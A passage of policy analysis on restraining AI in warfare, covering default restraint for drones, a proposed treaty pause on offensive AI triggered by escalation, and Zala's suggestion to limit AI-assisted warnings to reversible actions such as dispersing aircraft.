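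Under default restraint, a drone that loses contact would stop attacking and return. The Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, would have let officers launch when the leadership fell silent. Default restraint suits operations near another country's border, where failing to attack usually does less harm than an unwanted attack, but it is a poor rule for a ship under missile attack, because the enemy could disable the ship's weapons by jamming its radio.

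Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a broader kind of restraint, modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Under an international treaty, AI systems would pause or scale back offensive action once fighting escalated beyond an agreed level, while reconnaissance continued. They acknowledge that an aggressor might seize territory without triggering the pause, but argue that better measures of escalation could reduce the problem and that some tactical defeats would be worth accepting. However, no authority can halt all sides in a war the way a stock exchange can halt all trading, so a country that paused would be trusting its enemy to do the same.

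Governments could more easily restrict what a machine's warning may trigger. In the recommendations collected by Erskine, Benjamin Zala suggests using AI-assisted warnings only for tasks such as working out how to evade an attack. In the example, the air force could start moving its aircraft as soon as the alarm came, since it could bring them back if the alarm was false. The prime minister would then risk less by waiting to decide whether to bomb the launchers.
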